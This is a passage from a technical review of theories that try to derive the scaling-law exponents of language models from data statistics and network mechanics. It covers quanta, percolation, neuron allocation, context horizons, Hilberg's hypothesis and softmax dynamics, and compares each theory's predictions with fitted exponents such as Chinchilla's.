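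The measured exponents matched the theory less well. The size exponent was below $\alpha$ when $\alpha$ was small and above it when $\alpha$ was large. For training steps, the theory predicts the same exponent as for data, 0.29 in this case, but the measured value was 0.45. Learning time grew as the 0.81 power of a subtask's rarity instead of in the expected direct proportion, but that alone would raise the exponent only to about 0.35. Some of the remaining gap may arise because the curve steepens as a network nears the end of its list of only 500 subtasks.

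The data exponent has had a more successful test. In *Effective Frontiers*, Zou, Gong and colleagues (2026) describe learning as a boundary that moves down the ranked list, with nearly everything above it learned and nearly everything below it not yet learned. They trained small networks to reproduce an input token drawn from a set of 1,000, and chose how steeply the tokens' frequencies fell.

| Power at which frequency falls, $1+\alpha$ | Predicted data exponent | Measured data exponent |
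|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 0.231 | 0.240 |
| 1.5 | 0.333 | 0.340 |
| 1.7 | 0.412 | 0.430 |
| 1.9 | 0.474 | 0.490 |
| 2.1 | 0.524 | 0.550 |

In this intervention, changing the frequencies changed the exponent by about the predicted amount, although every measured value was slightly above the prediction. The result is weaker evidence about the mechanism. If one example were enough to learn a token, the error in the first row should have fallen several hundredfold between 1,000 and 100,000 examples, because the largest dataset would contain nearly every token. The exponent of 0.24 means it fell only threefold. The most likely reason is that the networks needed to see a token many times to learn it. The theory gives the same exponent in that case, but only while the boundary stays well short of the end of the list.

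The other exponents are less constrained. Zou and colleagues assume that the boundary advances as $N^{\gamma}$, with $\gamma$ anywhere between 0 and 1, so the size exponent is $\gamma\alpha$. In their networks, $\gamma$ was 0.53. With $\gamma$ free, the theory can match both the published Chinchilla exponents ($\gamma=0.87$) and the refitted ones ($\gamma=0.60$). The refit counts against the quantization model, and this theory avoids the same problem only by adding a constant whose value has to come from the fit.

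All these tests used items that the network could learn independently. Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, studied items that build on one another. For example, the eighth power of a number may be hard to learn directly but easy once the network can square. They derived that the time to learn an item is proportional to its difficulty, given what the network has already learned, and inversely proportional to its frequency. They trained networks on pairs of tasks in which a child task used the result of a parent task. Networks learned the parent first when the two tasks came up about equally often, but mostly learned the child first when it came up five times as often, which suggests that they had learned to solve it without the parent's result.

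So the list can depend on the corpus, since the two corpora in that experiment contained the same tasks but the networks apparently divided them into different units. The structure of the data can also change the shape of the learning curve. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) contrasts Hutter's learner with deep networks trained on data generated by layers of hidden rules. The deep networks have an S-shaped learning curve because they cannot infer the rules until they have enough examples to detect the correlations that reveal them.

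### The search for quanta in text

In language models, nobody knows the list of tasks beforehand. Michaud and colleagues examined Pythia, a family of similarly trained models of different sizes. They reasoned that if a model uses the same internal machinery for two predictions, training on either should adjust similar parameters. They took 10,000 tokens that the smallest model predicted confidently and correctly, calculated how training on each would adjust the parameters, and grouped tokens with similar adjustments. Many groups were coherent, including one made up of continuations of numerical sequences.

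Michaud and colleagues then ranked the groups by size. The loss of the Pythia models fell with an exponent of 0.083, so the theory predicts that group size should fall with rank as a power law with exponent 1.083. The measured exponent was 1.24, with an estimated uncertainty of 0.2 or more. They called the result very roughly compatible with the theory, which is fair, but it barely constrains the exponent. Subtracting one from 1.24 gives an $\alpha$ of 0.24, and an uncertainty of 0.2 gives a range from 0.04 to 0.44. That range includes both the Pythia exponent and Chinchilla's 0.34, which is about four times as large. When they applied the method to their artificial task, where the true exponent was 1.4, they got about 1.1.

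The choice of tokens is also a problem for extrapolation. Tokens that a 19-million-parameter model already predicts well reveal the common quanta, but a forecast depends on the frequencies of quanta that only much larger models will learn. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) adds that researchers can identify quanta only after the fact, and that the quanta they identify often do not correspond to interpretable skills.

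It is also unclear whether language models learn in discrete units. On most tokens, the Pythia models' loss fell at several model sizes rather than at just one. Michaud and colleagues could explain this by supposing that most predictions depend on many quanta, but they said discreteness was probably their riskiest assumption and that a smooth process might be the simpler explanation.

The quantization model's predicted relation between exponents also fits the evidence poorly. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the model usually underestimates the exponent for training steps. The paper proposes the Domino model, in which the step and size exponents are equal, and describes this as closer to published results. For Pythia, however, the quantization model overestimates the step exponent. The size exponent of 0.083 implies a step exponent of 0.077, but the measured values were between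 0.037 and 0.06.

The better evidence from real text concerns how model size and data interact. In the quantization model, whichever resource runs out first limits what a network learns, so extra text should do little for a small model that has no spare capacity and more for a large one. The Chinchilla formula adds separate loss terms for limited size and limited data, so extra text lowers the loss by the same amount at every size. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, trained models with 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters, making repeated passes over 100 million to 400 million tokens. Extra text helped the larger models more. A formula with a softer version of the quantization model's limit, and five fitted constants like Chinchilla's, predicted runs outside the fit better than either Chinchilla's formula or a law taken directly from the quantization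 model. The theory was therefore a good guide to the form of the law in this setting, although the exponents still came from a fit.

### A list that grows out of geometry

The quantization model assumes that frequencies follow a power law and derives a power law for loss. In *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution*, Brill (2024) tried to explain the frequencies too, using percolation theory, the mathematics of how randomly connected points form clusters. He treats the possible inputs as points on a grid and connects two neighbours if the same function gives the right answer for both. With few connections, the points form many small clusters, each a separate subtask. Above a critical density of connections, one huge cluster dominates, and the task becomes the single manifold of Sharma and Kaplan's theory.

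At the critical density, the number of clusters of size $s$ falls as $s^{-5/2}$ on every grid of six or more dimensions, so these grids form a universality class. The size of the $k$th largest cluster falls as $k^{-2}$, which gives the quantization model an $\alpha$ of 1. Brill did not fit this value to anything. The clusters have an intrinsic dimension of four, so the geometric formula $4/d$ also gives an exponent of 1 for learning each cluster more finely.

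Brill predicts a data exponent of 1/2. His size exponent depends on how many independent adjustments he assumes a network with $N$ parameters can make. If it can make $N$, the exponent is 1. If the number grows with the network's width, the exponent is 0.387, because he estimated that width in the Chinchilla family grows as $N^{0.387}$. Both Chinchilla fits have data exponents well below 1/2. Brill treats his exponents as the best that any network could achieve, so a lower measurement indicates room for improvement rather than a flaw in the theory. That may be reasonable, but then only a language model that scaled better than predicted could refute the theory.

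Brill's main assumption is that natural data lie near the critical density. He argues that far below it there would be almost nothing to generalize from, that far above it learning would be extremely inefficient, and that people select datasets worth learning from. He did not measure the density of any real dataset. His simulations matched the theory well, but the learner was a nearest-neighbour method that was given each point's cluster. It is therefore an open question whether neural networks trained on such data would follow the same laws.

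### Neurons as a shared supply

In a frequency-ordered model, a network finishes with one item and moves on to the next. Song, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Resource Model For Neural Scaling Laws*, proposed nearly the opposite: the network works on every subtask from the start and improves all of them as it grows. Neurons are the supply that the subtasks share, somewhat as cells share the blood in West, Brown and Enquist's model. The derivation has six premises:

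1. The loss on a subtask is inversely proportional to the number of neurons allocated to it.
2. As the network widens, each subtask keeps the same share of the neurons.
3. The total loss is a weighted sum of the losses on the subtasks.
4. The number of neurons at work is proportional to the network's width.
5. Depth grows in proportion to width.
6. The number of parameters is proportional to the square of the width times the depth.

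If subtask $i$ has a share $f_i$ of $n$ neurons and a weight $c_i$, the first three premises give

$$L-E=\sum_i\frac{c_i}{f_i\,n}\;\propto\;\frac{1}{n}.$$

The other three imply that $N$ grows as $n^3$, so the loss falls as $N^{-1/3}$. This exponent is close to Chinchilla's 0.34, and the theory has no adjustable constant.

Song and colleagues tested the first two premises on very small problems. They trained a network with 1,000 hidden neurons to square a number, with a penalty that encouraged it to leave neurons unused. They kept the width fixed, raised the importance of accuracy relative to the penalty, and counted the neurons the network used. The loss was roughly inversely proportional to that count. The same rule held for most of the other functions they tried, often after the loss first fell faster. When the network had to square two numbers, with one task weighted three times as heavily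 as the other, the ratio of neurons used for the two tasks stayed at about 2.35 as accuracy became more important.

They could not say why the loss falls as $1/n$. They thought several copies of the same calculation might average out one another's errors, but the copies made nearly the same errors, which averaging cannot remove. The penalty may partly explain the $1/n$ rate, because the geometric argument allows a much faster fall for a function of one number. If so, the rule need not hold when a developer trains a wider network without the penalty.

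Agreement with Chinchilla tests only the combined result of the six premises. Any theory in which loss is inversely proportional to width gives 1/3 once parameters grow as the cube of width, whether or not networks divide their neurons among subtasks. Liu and Gore reach the same number by another mechanism. Errors in two premises could also cancel. Parameters grow only approximately as the cube of width in these models. If width grows as $N^{0.387}$, as Brill estimated, the first four premises imply an exponent of 0.39. That is nearly two standard errors above the refitted 0.35, while 1/3 is within one standard error of it.

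Song and colleagues wrote that the match "could be a pure coincidence". Their institute, IAIFI, was less cautious in its online summary, which presents the exponent as derived from first principles, not fitted. The exponent is derived, but its agreement with the fitted value to within 0.01 means little, because Schaeffer and colleagues found that the fitted value depends heavily on how parameters are counted.

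| Source of the exponents | Size exponent | Data exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Published Chinchilla fit | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| 2024 refit | 0.35 | 0.37 |
| Michaud and colleagues, using the published size exponent | 0.34 (input) | 0.25 |
| Michaud and colleagues, using the refitted size exponent | 0.35 (input) | 0.26 |
| Brill | 1 or 0.39 | 0.50 |
| Song and colleagues | 0.33 | No prediction |

The change of fit does not weaken the case for the resource model, because the model predicts only the exponent that hardly changed. Its prediction would disagree badly with the fits without a floor, such as the one for Pythia, but those fits are as poor a comparison here as they were for the geometric theory.

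The fourth premise implies that extra depth adds parameters without lowering the loss. Song and colleagues inferred from this that widening a language model at constant depth should raise the exponent from 1/3 to 1/2. They proposed this test but did not run it. A result near 1/2 would be much better evidence for the theory than the match with Chinchilla, because the theory predicted the change in advance.

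### When the list ends or changes

For natural text, these theories mostly rest on assumptions rather than measurements. Nobody has measured the frequencies of quanta well enough to predict a language model's exponent from them, and Song and colleagues used only toy problems to measure how networks allocate neurons. Word frequencies cannot substitute for the frequencies of quanta. By Zipf's law, a word's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank, which would make $\alpha$ about zero, so the loss would hardly fall. *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025) instead connects word frequencies to the growth of vocabulary, and then to the predictability of long passages, but it needs a separate assumption at each step.

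A power-law loss also does not imply power-law frequencies. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026), transformers learned to predict random walks on networks of points, and their loss followed scaling laws even when the correlations in the data had no power-law structure.

If the premises are right, we can use them to predict some things about larger scales. Suppose the list ends after $M$ quanta. The reducible loss is then proportional to $n^{-\alpha}-M^{-\alpha}$. With $\alpha=1/3$, its local exponent is 0.37 when the model has learned a thousandth of the list and 0.67 when it has learned an eighth. A fit would not show that the list ends, because its floor would absorb the constant $M^{-\alpha}$, as in Maloney and colleagues' model, and come out too low. As the model grew, its loss would match the forecast until it had learned the last quantum, then stop falling while the forecast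 kept falling.

Hutter saw the effect of a finite list when he applied his learner to the words of a single book. A power law fitted the error reasonably well at first, but the error then fell faster because a book contains a limited number of different words. It is unknown whether the list of things to learn from all human text ends soon enough to matter, and none of these theories gives a value for $M$.

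A change of corpus is a more immediate concern. Suppose a developer selects training text so that rare quanta appear more often, with frequencies falling as $k^{-1.1}$ instead of $k^{-4/3}$, and leaves the test text unchanged. The quantization model then predicts that the data exponent rises from 0.25 to 0.30 and the size exponent stays at 1/3. Zou and colleagues likewise suggest pruning the data to improve the exponent. If the developer instead adds a large body of text with a heavier tail of rare quanta, and the test text includes it too, both exponents eventually fall towards the lower values set by that tail. Predicting when this happens would require knowing the frequencies of quanta in each corpus, including quanta too rare for any existing model to have learned.

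## Can the exponent be computed from measured statistics of text?

Cagnetta and colleagues derive the data exponent from counts of how often two words occur a given distance apart and from a measurement of how much prediction improves with longer contexts. Unlike the quanta in a body of text, which nobody can list, these word pairs can be counted. The derivation adjusts no constant to fit the curve of loss against data.

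### How far back a model can look

Cagnetta and colleagues' theory uses two properties of a text. One is how strongly tokens are correlated at a distance of $n$ tokens. For each pair of tokens, the covariance is the probability that they appear $n$ tokens apart minus the product of their frequencies, which would be the probability if they were independent. They put these covariances in a matrix and use its largest singular value, which measures the strongest pattern in the matrix, as the strength of correlation. They find that this strength falls roughly as $n^{-\beta}$. This $\beta$ describes the text and is not the data exponent in the Chinchilla formula.

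The other property is the conditional entropy $H_n$, the loss of an ideal predictor that sees the previous $n$ tokens. Extra context never makes an ideal predictor worse, so $H_n$ can only fall or stay level as $n$ grows. The theory assumes that it approaches its limit $H_\infty$ as a power law:

$$H_n-H_\infty\propto n^{-\gamma}.$$

In a corpus of $D$ tokens, chance alone produces apparent covariances of about $1/\sqrt{D}$. A real correlation stands out only if it is stronger than this noise, which requires $n^{-\beta}$ to exceed roughly $D^{-1/2}$. The greatest distance at which it does so is the prediction horizon,

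$$n^*\propto D^{1/(2\beta)}.$$

The theory assumes that a model trained on $D$ tokens learns nothing useful from tokens beyond the horizon, but makes good use of those within it. Its loss is then close to the entropy at the horizon, so

$$L-H_\infty\propto (n^*)^{-\gamma}\propto D^{-\gamma/(2\beta)}.$$

The data exponent is therefore $\gamma/(2\beta)$. For a collection of Wikipedia articles, $\beta=0.94$ and $\gamma=0.265$. Doubling the distance cuts the correlation to 52 percent of its strength, so detecting it takes 3.7 times as much text. With that much text, a model can look twice as far back, which reduces its loss above $H_\infty$ by 17 percent.

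A model may also make poor use of the tokens within its horizon. If this second source of error falls as $D^{-\delta}$, the data exponent becomes the smaller of $\delta$ and $\gamma/(2\beta)$, because the slower decline dominates. Unlike $\gamma$ and $\beta$, $\delta$ depends on the network. Cagnetta and colleagues expect shallow networks to have a low $\delta$, because the number of possible contexts grows rapidly with context length. So besides its premises about text, the theory needs the premise that a deep network learns the structure within its horizon faster than the horizon expands.

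The horizon is not an absolute limit either. On artificial data with a simple hierarchical structure, convolutional networks, which apply the same operation at every position, can do better than the pairwise correlations would suggest. But *Intrinsic Entropy of Context Length Scaling in LLMs* (Shi et al., 2026) gives the basic idea some independent support, since it also concludes that training set size determines an optimal context length.

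### Tests on two small corpora

Cagnetta and colleagues tested the formula on TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They trained GPT-2-style transformers on both, with two ways of encoding a token's position, and LLaMA-style transformers on TinyStories. Most of the GPT-2-style models had about 98 million parameters, and the largest had 600 million. For each amount of text, they tuned the training settings and checked whether a larger model would do better, so that only the amount of text would limit performance.

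| | TinyStories | WikiText |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy exponent $\gamma$ | 0.325 ± 0.003 | 0.265 ± 0.016 |
| Correlation exponent $\beta$ | 0.88 ± 0.06 | 0.94 ± 0.16 |
| Predicted data exponent | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |
| Measured exponent, first 5 dataset sizes | 0.177 to 0.195 | 0.132 to 0.155 |
| Measured exponent, first 8 dataset sizes | 0.173 to 0.185 | 0.147 to 0.161 |
| Measured exponent, first 12 dataset sizes | 0.149 to 0.175 | |

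The measured ranges are 95 percent confidence intervals. With five dataset sizes, the predicted and measured exponents agree very closely for both corpora. This agreement is much better evidence than the match between a derived value of 1/3 and Chinchilla's size exponent, because the theory predicts a different exponent for each corpus from that corpus's properties.

The agreement weakens as the fits include more of the TinyStories data. The midpoint of the measured range falls from 0.186 with five dataset sizes to 0.162 with twelve, so the slope over the largest datasets must be lower still. With twelve sizes, the measured ranges for the two corpora overlap. One likely reason for the drop is that most of the stories end within 200 tokens, so a model gains little from longer contexts. The predicted difference between the corpora is also uncertain, at 0.044 with a standard error of about 0.028.

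In a second test, which uses more of the theory, Cagnetta and colleagues separated each model's loss by the number $n$ of preceding tokens available and plotted loss against data for each $n$. If the theory is right, dividing the amount of data by $n^{2\beta}$ and multiplying the loss by $n^{\gamma}$ should bring these curves together. For the GPT-2-style models, the curves did collapse onto nearly a single curve, and the match became visibly worse when they moved $\beta$ outside its error range. This is stronger evidence than one correct slope, which could more easily be a coincidence.

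The LLaMA-style models were an exception. Their curves collapsed best with $\beta$ at about 0.65, well below the measured 0.88. Putting 0.65 into the formula would give a data exponent of 0.25, but the models' actual slope was compatible with the original prediction of 0.185. So no single value of $\beta$ gives both the best collapse and the right slope for these models. Cagnetta and colleagues attribute this to the limited range or the architecture but don't explain it further.

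They also checked the premise about learning. In GPT-2-style models trained on TinyStories, they looked at the loss with up to 12 tokens of context. For each context length, they used only datasets at least ten times larger than the theory requires. At every length, the remaining error fell faster than the predicted power law for the overall loss. This is direct evidence that the derived term dominates, though only for contexts shorter than an average sentence.

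### The missing floor

Cagnetta and colleagues fitted $\gamma$ and the measured data exponents to the total entropy and the total loss, without subtracting $H_\infty$. If $H_\infty$ is well above zero, both sets of exponents are too low, and the test cannot detect the error. When a model's loss equals the entropy at its horizon, the local slope of the loss against data equals the local slope of the entropy against distance divided by $2\beta$, whatever the shape of the entropy curve. Leaving $H_\infty$ in lowers both slopes by the same factor, so the prediction still succeeds.

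Suppose half of the loss in the WikiText runs is an irreducible floor. The reducible loss would then have an exponent of about 0.28, while a fit without a floor would give 0.14. The theory would still hold in its general form, but extending the fitted line would underestimate the loss, because the true curve flattens towards the floor.

This is one reason not to compare 0.14 directly with the Chinchilla data exponents of 0.28 and 0.37. Another is that the GPT-2-style models made 8 to 20 passes over their training text, while the Chinchilla runs made less than one. The exponents in these tests describe the benefit of more distinct text after a model has learned what it can from repeated passes.

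### Hilberg's hypothesis

The assumption that entropy falls as a power of context length is older than language models. In 1951 Claude Shannon estimated the entropy of English by asking people to guess the next character. He thought extra context stopped helping at around 100 characters. In 1990 Wolfgang Hilberg argued that Shannon's data fitted a continuing decline, proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the context length. If that decline continued forever, the entropy per character would approach zero as the context grew.

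Later researchers allowed for a floor and a different exponent. In this form, Hilberg's hypothesis says that the entropy of a passage of $t$ tokens is $H_\infty t$ plus a term that grows as $t^{\eta}$, with $\eta$ between 0 and 1. The entropy of the next token is the increase from adding it, so $H_n-H_\infty$ falls as $n^{-(1-\eta)}$ and

$$\gamma=1-\eta.$$

Hilberg's original estimate gives a $\gamma$ of 0.5. A study that estimated entropy with a compression program on billion-token corpora found an $\eta$ of about 0.8 across many languages, which gives a $\gamma$ of about 0.2. The two values from Cagnetta and colleagues fall between these. *L$^2$M* (2025) supports a relaxed version of Hilberg's hypothesis. It used language models to estimate how much one block of text reveals about the next, and found that this grows as a power of the blocks' length.

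*Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025) used four language models to play Shannon's guessing game with much longer contexts. On C4, a large collection of web pages, the loss was still falling at around 10,000 characters of context, or roughly 2,000 tokens, but much more slowly than shorter contexts would suggest. On poetry it seemed to level off. A value of $\gamma$ measured over the first few tokens may therefore be too high for long contexts.

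### From word counts to a limit on learning

Łukasz Dębowski's *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* also derives a neural scaling law through Hilberg's hypothesis, but it starts from word frequencies and does not require measuring how correlations fade.

Suppose that the frequency of the $k$th most common word is proportional to $k^{-1/\eta}$, a slightly steeper version of Zipf's law. Hutter's argument about features, applied to words, then gives Heaps' law, which states that the first $t$ tokens of a text contain about $t^{\eta}$ different words.

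Dębowski connects vocabulary to entropy using an artificial text called a Santa Fe process. Each token names one item from an endless numbered list of facts and states whether it is true, which was decided by an independent coin flip. A reader who remembers everything, like Hutter's learner, can't predict the answer the first time a fact appears but knows it every time after that. The number of unpredictable answers in a text is therefore the number of different facts it mentions. If that number grows as $t^{\eta}$, so does the extra term in the entropy, as Hilberg's hypothesis requires.

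The last step applies well beyond Santa Fe processes. A model trained on $t$ tokens cannot, on average, predict new text better than an ideal predictor that remembers all $t$ of them. The model's parameters also hold a limited amount of information. With enough test text and suitable limits on compute, this gives

$$\text{data exponent}\le 1-\eta,\qquad \text{size exponent}\le\frac{1-\eta}{\eta}.$$

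These are upper limits on the exponents, not predictions. With $\eta=0.8$, they are 0.20 for data and 0.25 for size. We learn little from Kaplan and colleagues' exponents of 0.095 and 0.076, which are far below these limits. Both Chinchilla fits give exponents above the limits, which is a bigger problem because no learner should be able to exceed them.

Several things could explain the mismatch. If the fitted Chinchilla floor is above the true $H_\infty$, its exponents are too steep for this comparison. A compression program is also a weaker predictor than a modern language model, so it may give the wrong $\eta$. The step from Zipf's law to Heaps' law assumes that words don't cluster too much, but in real text, a rare word that has just appeared is much more likely to appear again. Dębowski allows for this by weakening the bound. With moderate clustering, the data ceiling implied by word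 frequencies could rise from 0.20 to 0.40. That would be high enough for both Chinchilla fits, but a ceiling that can vary this much does little to constrain a forecast.

The two theories are compatible if correlations fade fast enough. Since $\gamma=1-\eta$, the ceiling on the data exponent is $\gamma$, provided that the same $\gamma$ holds over distances as long as the training text. The formula $\gamma/(2\beta)$ is below this ceiling when $\beta>1/2$, which is true in both corpora. If $\beta$ were less than $1/2$, the horizon would grow faster than the amount of text the model had read, and the formula could not hold.

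### From tens of tokens to thousands

Cagnetta and colleagues report that the horizon in their largest runs was a few tens of tokens. Kai Nakaishi, who presented the theory to a Japanese workshop, puts it at about ten. He also asks what happens once structure larger than a sentence starts to matter (Nakaishi, 2026, *SNLP2026 中石 発表スライド(Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the Statistics of Natural Language)*).

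Suppose the horizon is 30 tokens after training on 100 million tokens, roughly the size of WikiText. With $\beta=0.94$, the formula implies that training on a trillion tokens would extend the horizon by a factor of 134, to about 4,000 tokens. Raising $\beta$ by its standard error would reduce this to 2,000, and lowering it by the same amount would increase it to 11,000. Training on 200 trillion tokens would give a horizon of about 67,000 tokens, the length of a short novel. Using the formula for today's training sets therefore assumes that exponents measured over a few sentences also hold over chapters.

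WikiText is already evidence against this, because its correlations follow a broken power law, with one exponent at short distances and another at longer ones. Cagnetta and colleagues estimated $\beta$ from distances of up to 32 tokens. That range is reasonable for models with a horizon that short, but the second exponent would matter once the horizon passed the break. They estimated WikiText's $\gamma$ from an even shorter range, the first three points of the entropy curve, because only these had clearly stopped changing as the training set grew.

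The table shows the effect of a different $\beta$ beyond 30 tokens, with $\gamma$ kept at 0.265.

| $\beta$ beyond 30 tokens | Horizon at 1 trillion tokens | Data exponent | Reducible loss left after 10,000 times more text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 65,000 | 0.22 | 13% |
| 0.94 | 4,000 | 0.14 | 27% |
| 1.50 | 650 | 0.09 | 44% |

The loss falls faster when correlations fade slowly, because distant tokens then become useful with less additional text. Measurements of real text at longer distances conflict on which case applies. Wieczyński and Dębowski (2025), in *Long-Range Dependence in Word Time Series*, represented words as vectors that reflect their meaning and measured how the correlation between the vectors declined over distances up to 1,000 words. The power laws they fitted to English books had an average exponent of 0.33. $\beta$ describes a different measure of correlation, but if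 it were also 0.33, the data exponent would be 0.40, well above the ceiling of 0.265.

They thought that a stretched exponential usually looked closer to the data than a power law, although its average fitting errors were no lower. A stretched exponential keeps getting steeper on a log-log plot. For one novel, *Cecilia: A Story of Modern Rome*, their fitted curve has a local exponent of 0.50 at 100 words and 1.02 at 1,000, and extending it gives 2.1 at 10,000. If these were values of $\beta$, the data exponent would fall from 0.26 to 0.13 and then to 0.06 as the horizon grew. The loss would not follow a power law, although a small part of the curve could easily look like one.

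The results for characters are even more confusing. Scheibner and colleagues measured the mutual information between characters, meaning how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. In C4 it fell slowly, as distance to the power −0.12, over at least a hundredfold range of distances. Mutual information is roughly proportional to the square of a weak correlation, so this corresponds to a $\beta$ of about 0.06. At that $\beta$, detecting a correlation a hundred times further away would take only 1.7 times as much text, compared with almost 6,000 times at a $\beta$ of 0.94.

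A model surely can't master long documents that easily. Part of the correlation may come from features shared by a whole page, such as its topic or format, which are easy to detect from almost any distance but carry little information about how its paragraphs fit together. In that case, visible correlations would no longer indicate which structure a model can learn, and the limiting factor would be how well it learns within its horizon. In English Wikipedia, which is closer to WikiText, the mutual information was lower and seemed to drop more abruptly beyond about 1,000 characters. That would lower the data exponent.

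Scheibner and colleagues' training experiment supports the general idea of an expanding horizon. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model and measured its loss at intervals. Its predictions from short contexts soon stopped improving, while those from long contexts kept improving slowly. But the slow decline of entropy in long contexts casts doubt on the fitted exponent. If $\gamma$ fell to half its WikiText value and $\beta$ stayed the same, the data exponent would be 0.07 instead of 0.14.

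A forecaster can measure $\beta$ at long distances without training a model, by counting pairs of tokens in a large enough corpus. Measuring $\gamma$ is harder. Cagnetta and colleagues estimate it from trained models, and by their theory a model can be used to measure the entropy at a given distance only after it has trained on enough text to make use of context that long. Someone planning the 200-trillion-token run could measure correlations between tokens 67,000 apart in advance, but would need a model trained on about 200 trillion tokens to measure the entropy at that distance.

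## Are the exponents the same whatever the text?

Cagnetta and colleagues derive a separate data exponent for each corpus. Liu and Gore argue that the exponent is the same for a wide range of texts. In their view, a few generic features of transformers fix the exponents and put today's language models in a single universality class. The text, the optimizer and the details of the network affect only the coefficients and the floor. Their formula is

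$$L-L_0=c_m\,m^{-1}+c_\ell\,\ell^{-1}+c_\tau\,\tau^{-1/3}.$$

Here $m$ is the width (how many numbers the network uses to represent a token), $\ell$ is the depth (how many layers it has), $\tau$ is training time and $L_0$ is the floor. Liu and Gore measure training time by adding up the learning rate over all steps, because a higher learning rate moves the parameters further in each step. They present the shared exponents as a hypothesis that still needs verification.

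### Training time and the softmax function

A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total of the exponentials. Putting nearly all the probability on one token requires logits that are far apart, and training spreads them slowly.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions*, worked out how slowly. Suppose the network already ranks the tokens correctly, and let $s$ be the standard deviation of its logits. They showed that the loss then falls as $1/s$. A follow-up by Liu, Kangaslahti and Gore (2026), *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate*, gives a simple reason. The remaining loss comes mostly from near ties, contexts in which the top two logits differ by less than about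 one. All the gaps widen in proportion to $s$, so the share of contexts with a near tie shrinks as $1/s$. Gradient descent changes $s$ at a rate proportional to the slope of the loss, which is $1/s^2$, so

$$\frac{ds}{d\tau}\propto\frac{1}{s^2},\qquad s\propto\tau^{1/3},\qquad L\propto\frac{1}{s}\propto\tau^{-1/3}.$$

Eight times as much training halves this part of the loss. The frequencies of words or skills don't enter the argument at all.

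The text can change the exponent through the near ties. If the frequency of gaps fell in proportion to their size, the loss would fall as $1/s^2$ and the same steps would give an exponent of 1/2. If every context had a clear winner, the exponent would be 1. The derivation requires text in which near ties keep occurring at arbitrarily small gaps, and the follow-up found that they do in the largest Pythia model.

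In the original experiments, one-layer networks learned to imitate a fixed network with 128 possible outputs. When the target probabilities were nearly flat, the loss fell roughly exponentially. When they were sharply peaked, it fell as a power law with an exponent close to 1/3, even if the inputs also had a power-law structure.

It is less clear that a language model's output is in the right regime. The power law should hold while $s$ is well above about 4.55 and well below the spread of the target. Liu and colleagues estimated from Chinchilla's published floor that the target's spread is at least 6.87. If the spread is close to 6.87, the window is very narrow, because $s$ grows as $\tau^{1/3}$ and going from 4.55 to 6.87 takes only 3.4 times as much training. The refit's higher floor would make the window even narrower. In Pythia, the output logits stopped spreading partway through training,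 but the loss kept falling at the same rate. Liu and colleagues attributed this later decline to parameters changing direction rather than growing, but they have no derivation for this.

In the follow-up, Liu and colleagues looked for the bottleneck elsewhere in the network. Attention, the step in which each token draws information from earlier ones, also uses softmax to weight those earlier tokens. Many attention weights are much more peaked than the output probabilities. In the largest Pythia model, the logits in some attention heads kept growing at roughly the predicted rate late in training, while those at the output did not. Liu and colleagues then trained a 160-million-parameter model to match another model's logits directly, without the output softmax. If that softmax had been the only bottleneck, the loss should have converged much faster. It still had a tail with an exponent of about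 1/3, so the original explanation was at best incomplete. The exponent stayed the same because the theory gives 1/3 wherever in the network the slow softmax is. This makes the prediction robust, but it also means that the exponent alone cannot confirm the mechanism.

### Width, depth and model size

A language model has to represent more than 50,000 tokens, and an unknown number of more abstract features, in at most a few thousand dimensions. It can't give each feature a direction perpendicular to all the others, so the features overlap. Researchers call this superposition. In a model of width $m$, the squares of a unit vector's $m$ components add up to one, so the squared overlap between two random directions averages $1/m$. If this overlap determines the loss, doubling the width halves the loss.

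*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) tested this with a small network that compresses up to 10,240 features into far fewer dimensions and then reconstructs them. Changing the weight decay strengthened or weakened superposition without changing the data. With weak superposition, the network stored the most common features and dropped the rest. When feature frequencies fell with rank $i$ as $i^{-a}$, the width exponent was then about $a-1$, much as in the quantization model. With strong superposition, the exponent was close to 1 whether the frequencies fell exponentially, linearly or as a power law, and it rose above 1 only when $a$ exceeded about 1.5. For $a=1.2$, the same data would therefore give an exponent of about 0.2 or about 1, depending on the weight decay.

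Token frequencies in real text have an $a$ of about 1, which is below 1.5. Liu and colleagues fitted a width exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04 across four families of open models with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. But the models in these families also get deeper as they get wider, so the fit does not isolate the effect of width. Token frequencies are also a proxy for feature frequencies, and nobody has measured how steeply the frequencies of more abstract features fall.

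*Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways a network with $\ell$ layers could use its depth. If the layers take successive steps along a smooth path, each one makes an error of order $1/\ell^2$. When these errors are independent, they add up to about $\ell^{-3/2}$, and since loss grows as the square of the error, it falls as $1/\ell^3$. If each layer instead makes its own rough estimate of the full output, the network averages $\ell$ estimates and the loss falls as $1/\ell$.

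Small networks did both, depending on what they were trained to imitate. Language models seemed closer to averaging. In a 410-million-parameter Pythia model, the middle layers changed the representation by similar small amounts for 99.6 percent of tokens, and successive changes pointed in largely unrelated directions. A fit to about 200 Chinchilla runs gave a depth exponent of 1.2 ± 0.3, which is far from 3 but does not precisely confirm 1. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out another mechanism with the same exponent, and that they proposed the separate terms for width and depth without deriving them.

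The exponent for model size follows from these two. A transformer has about $12m^2\ell$ parameters. For a fixed number of parameters, $c_m/m+c_\ell/\ell$ is smallest when

$$\frac{m}{\ell}=\frac{c_m}{2c_\ell},$$

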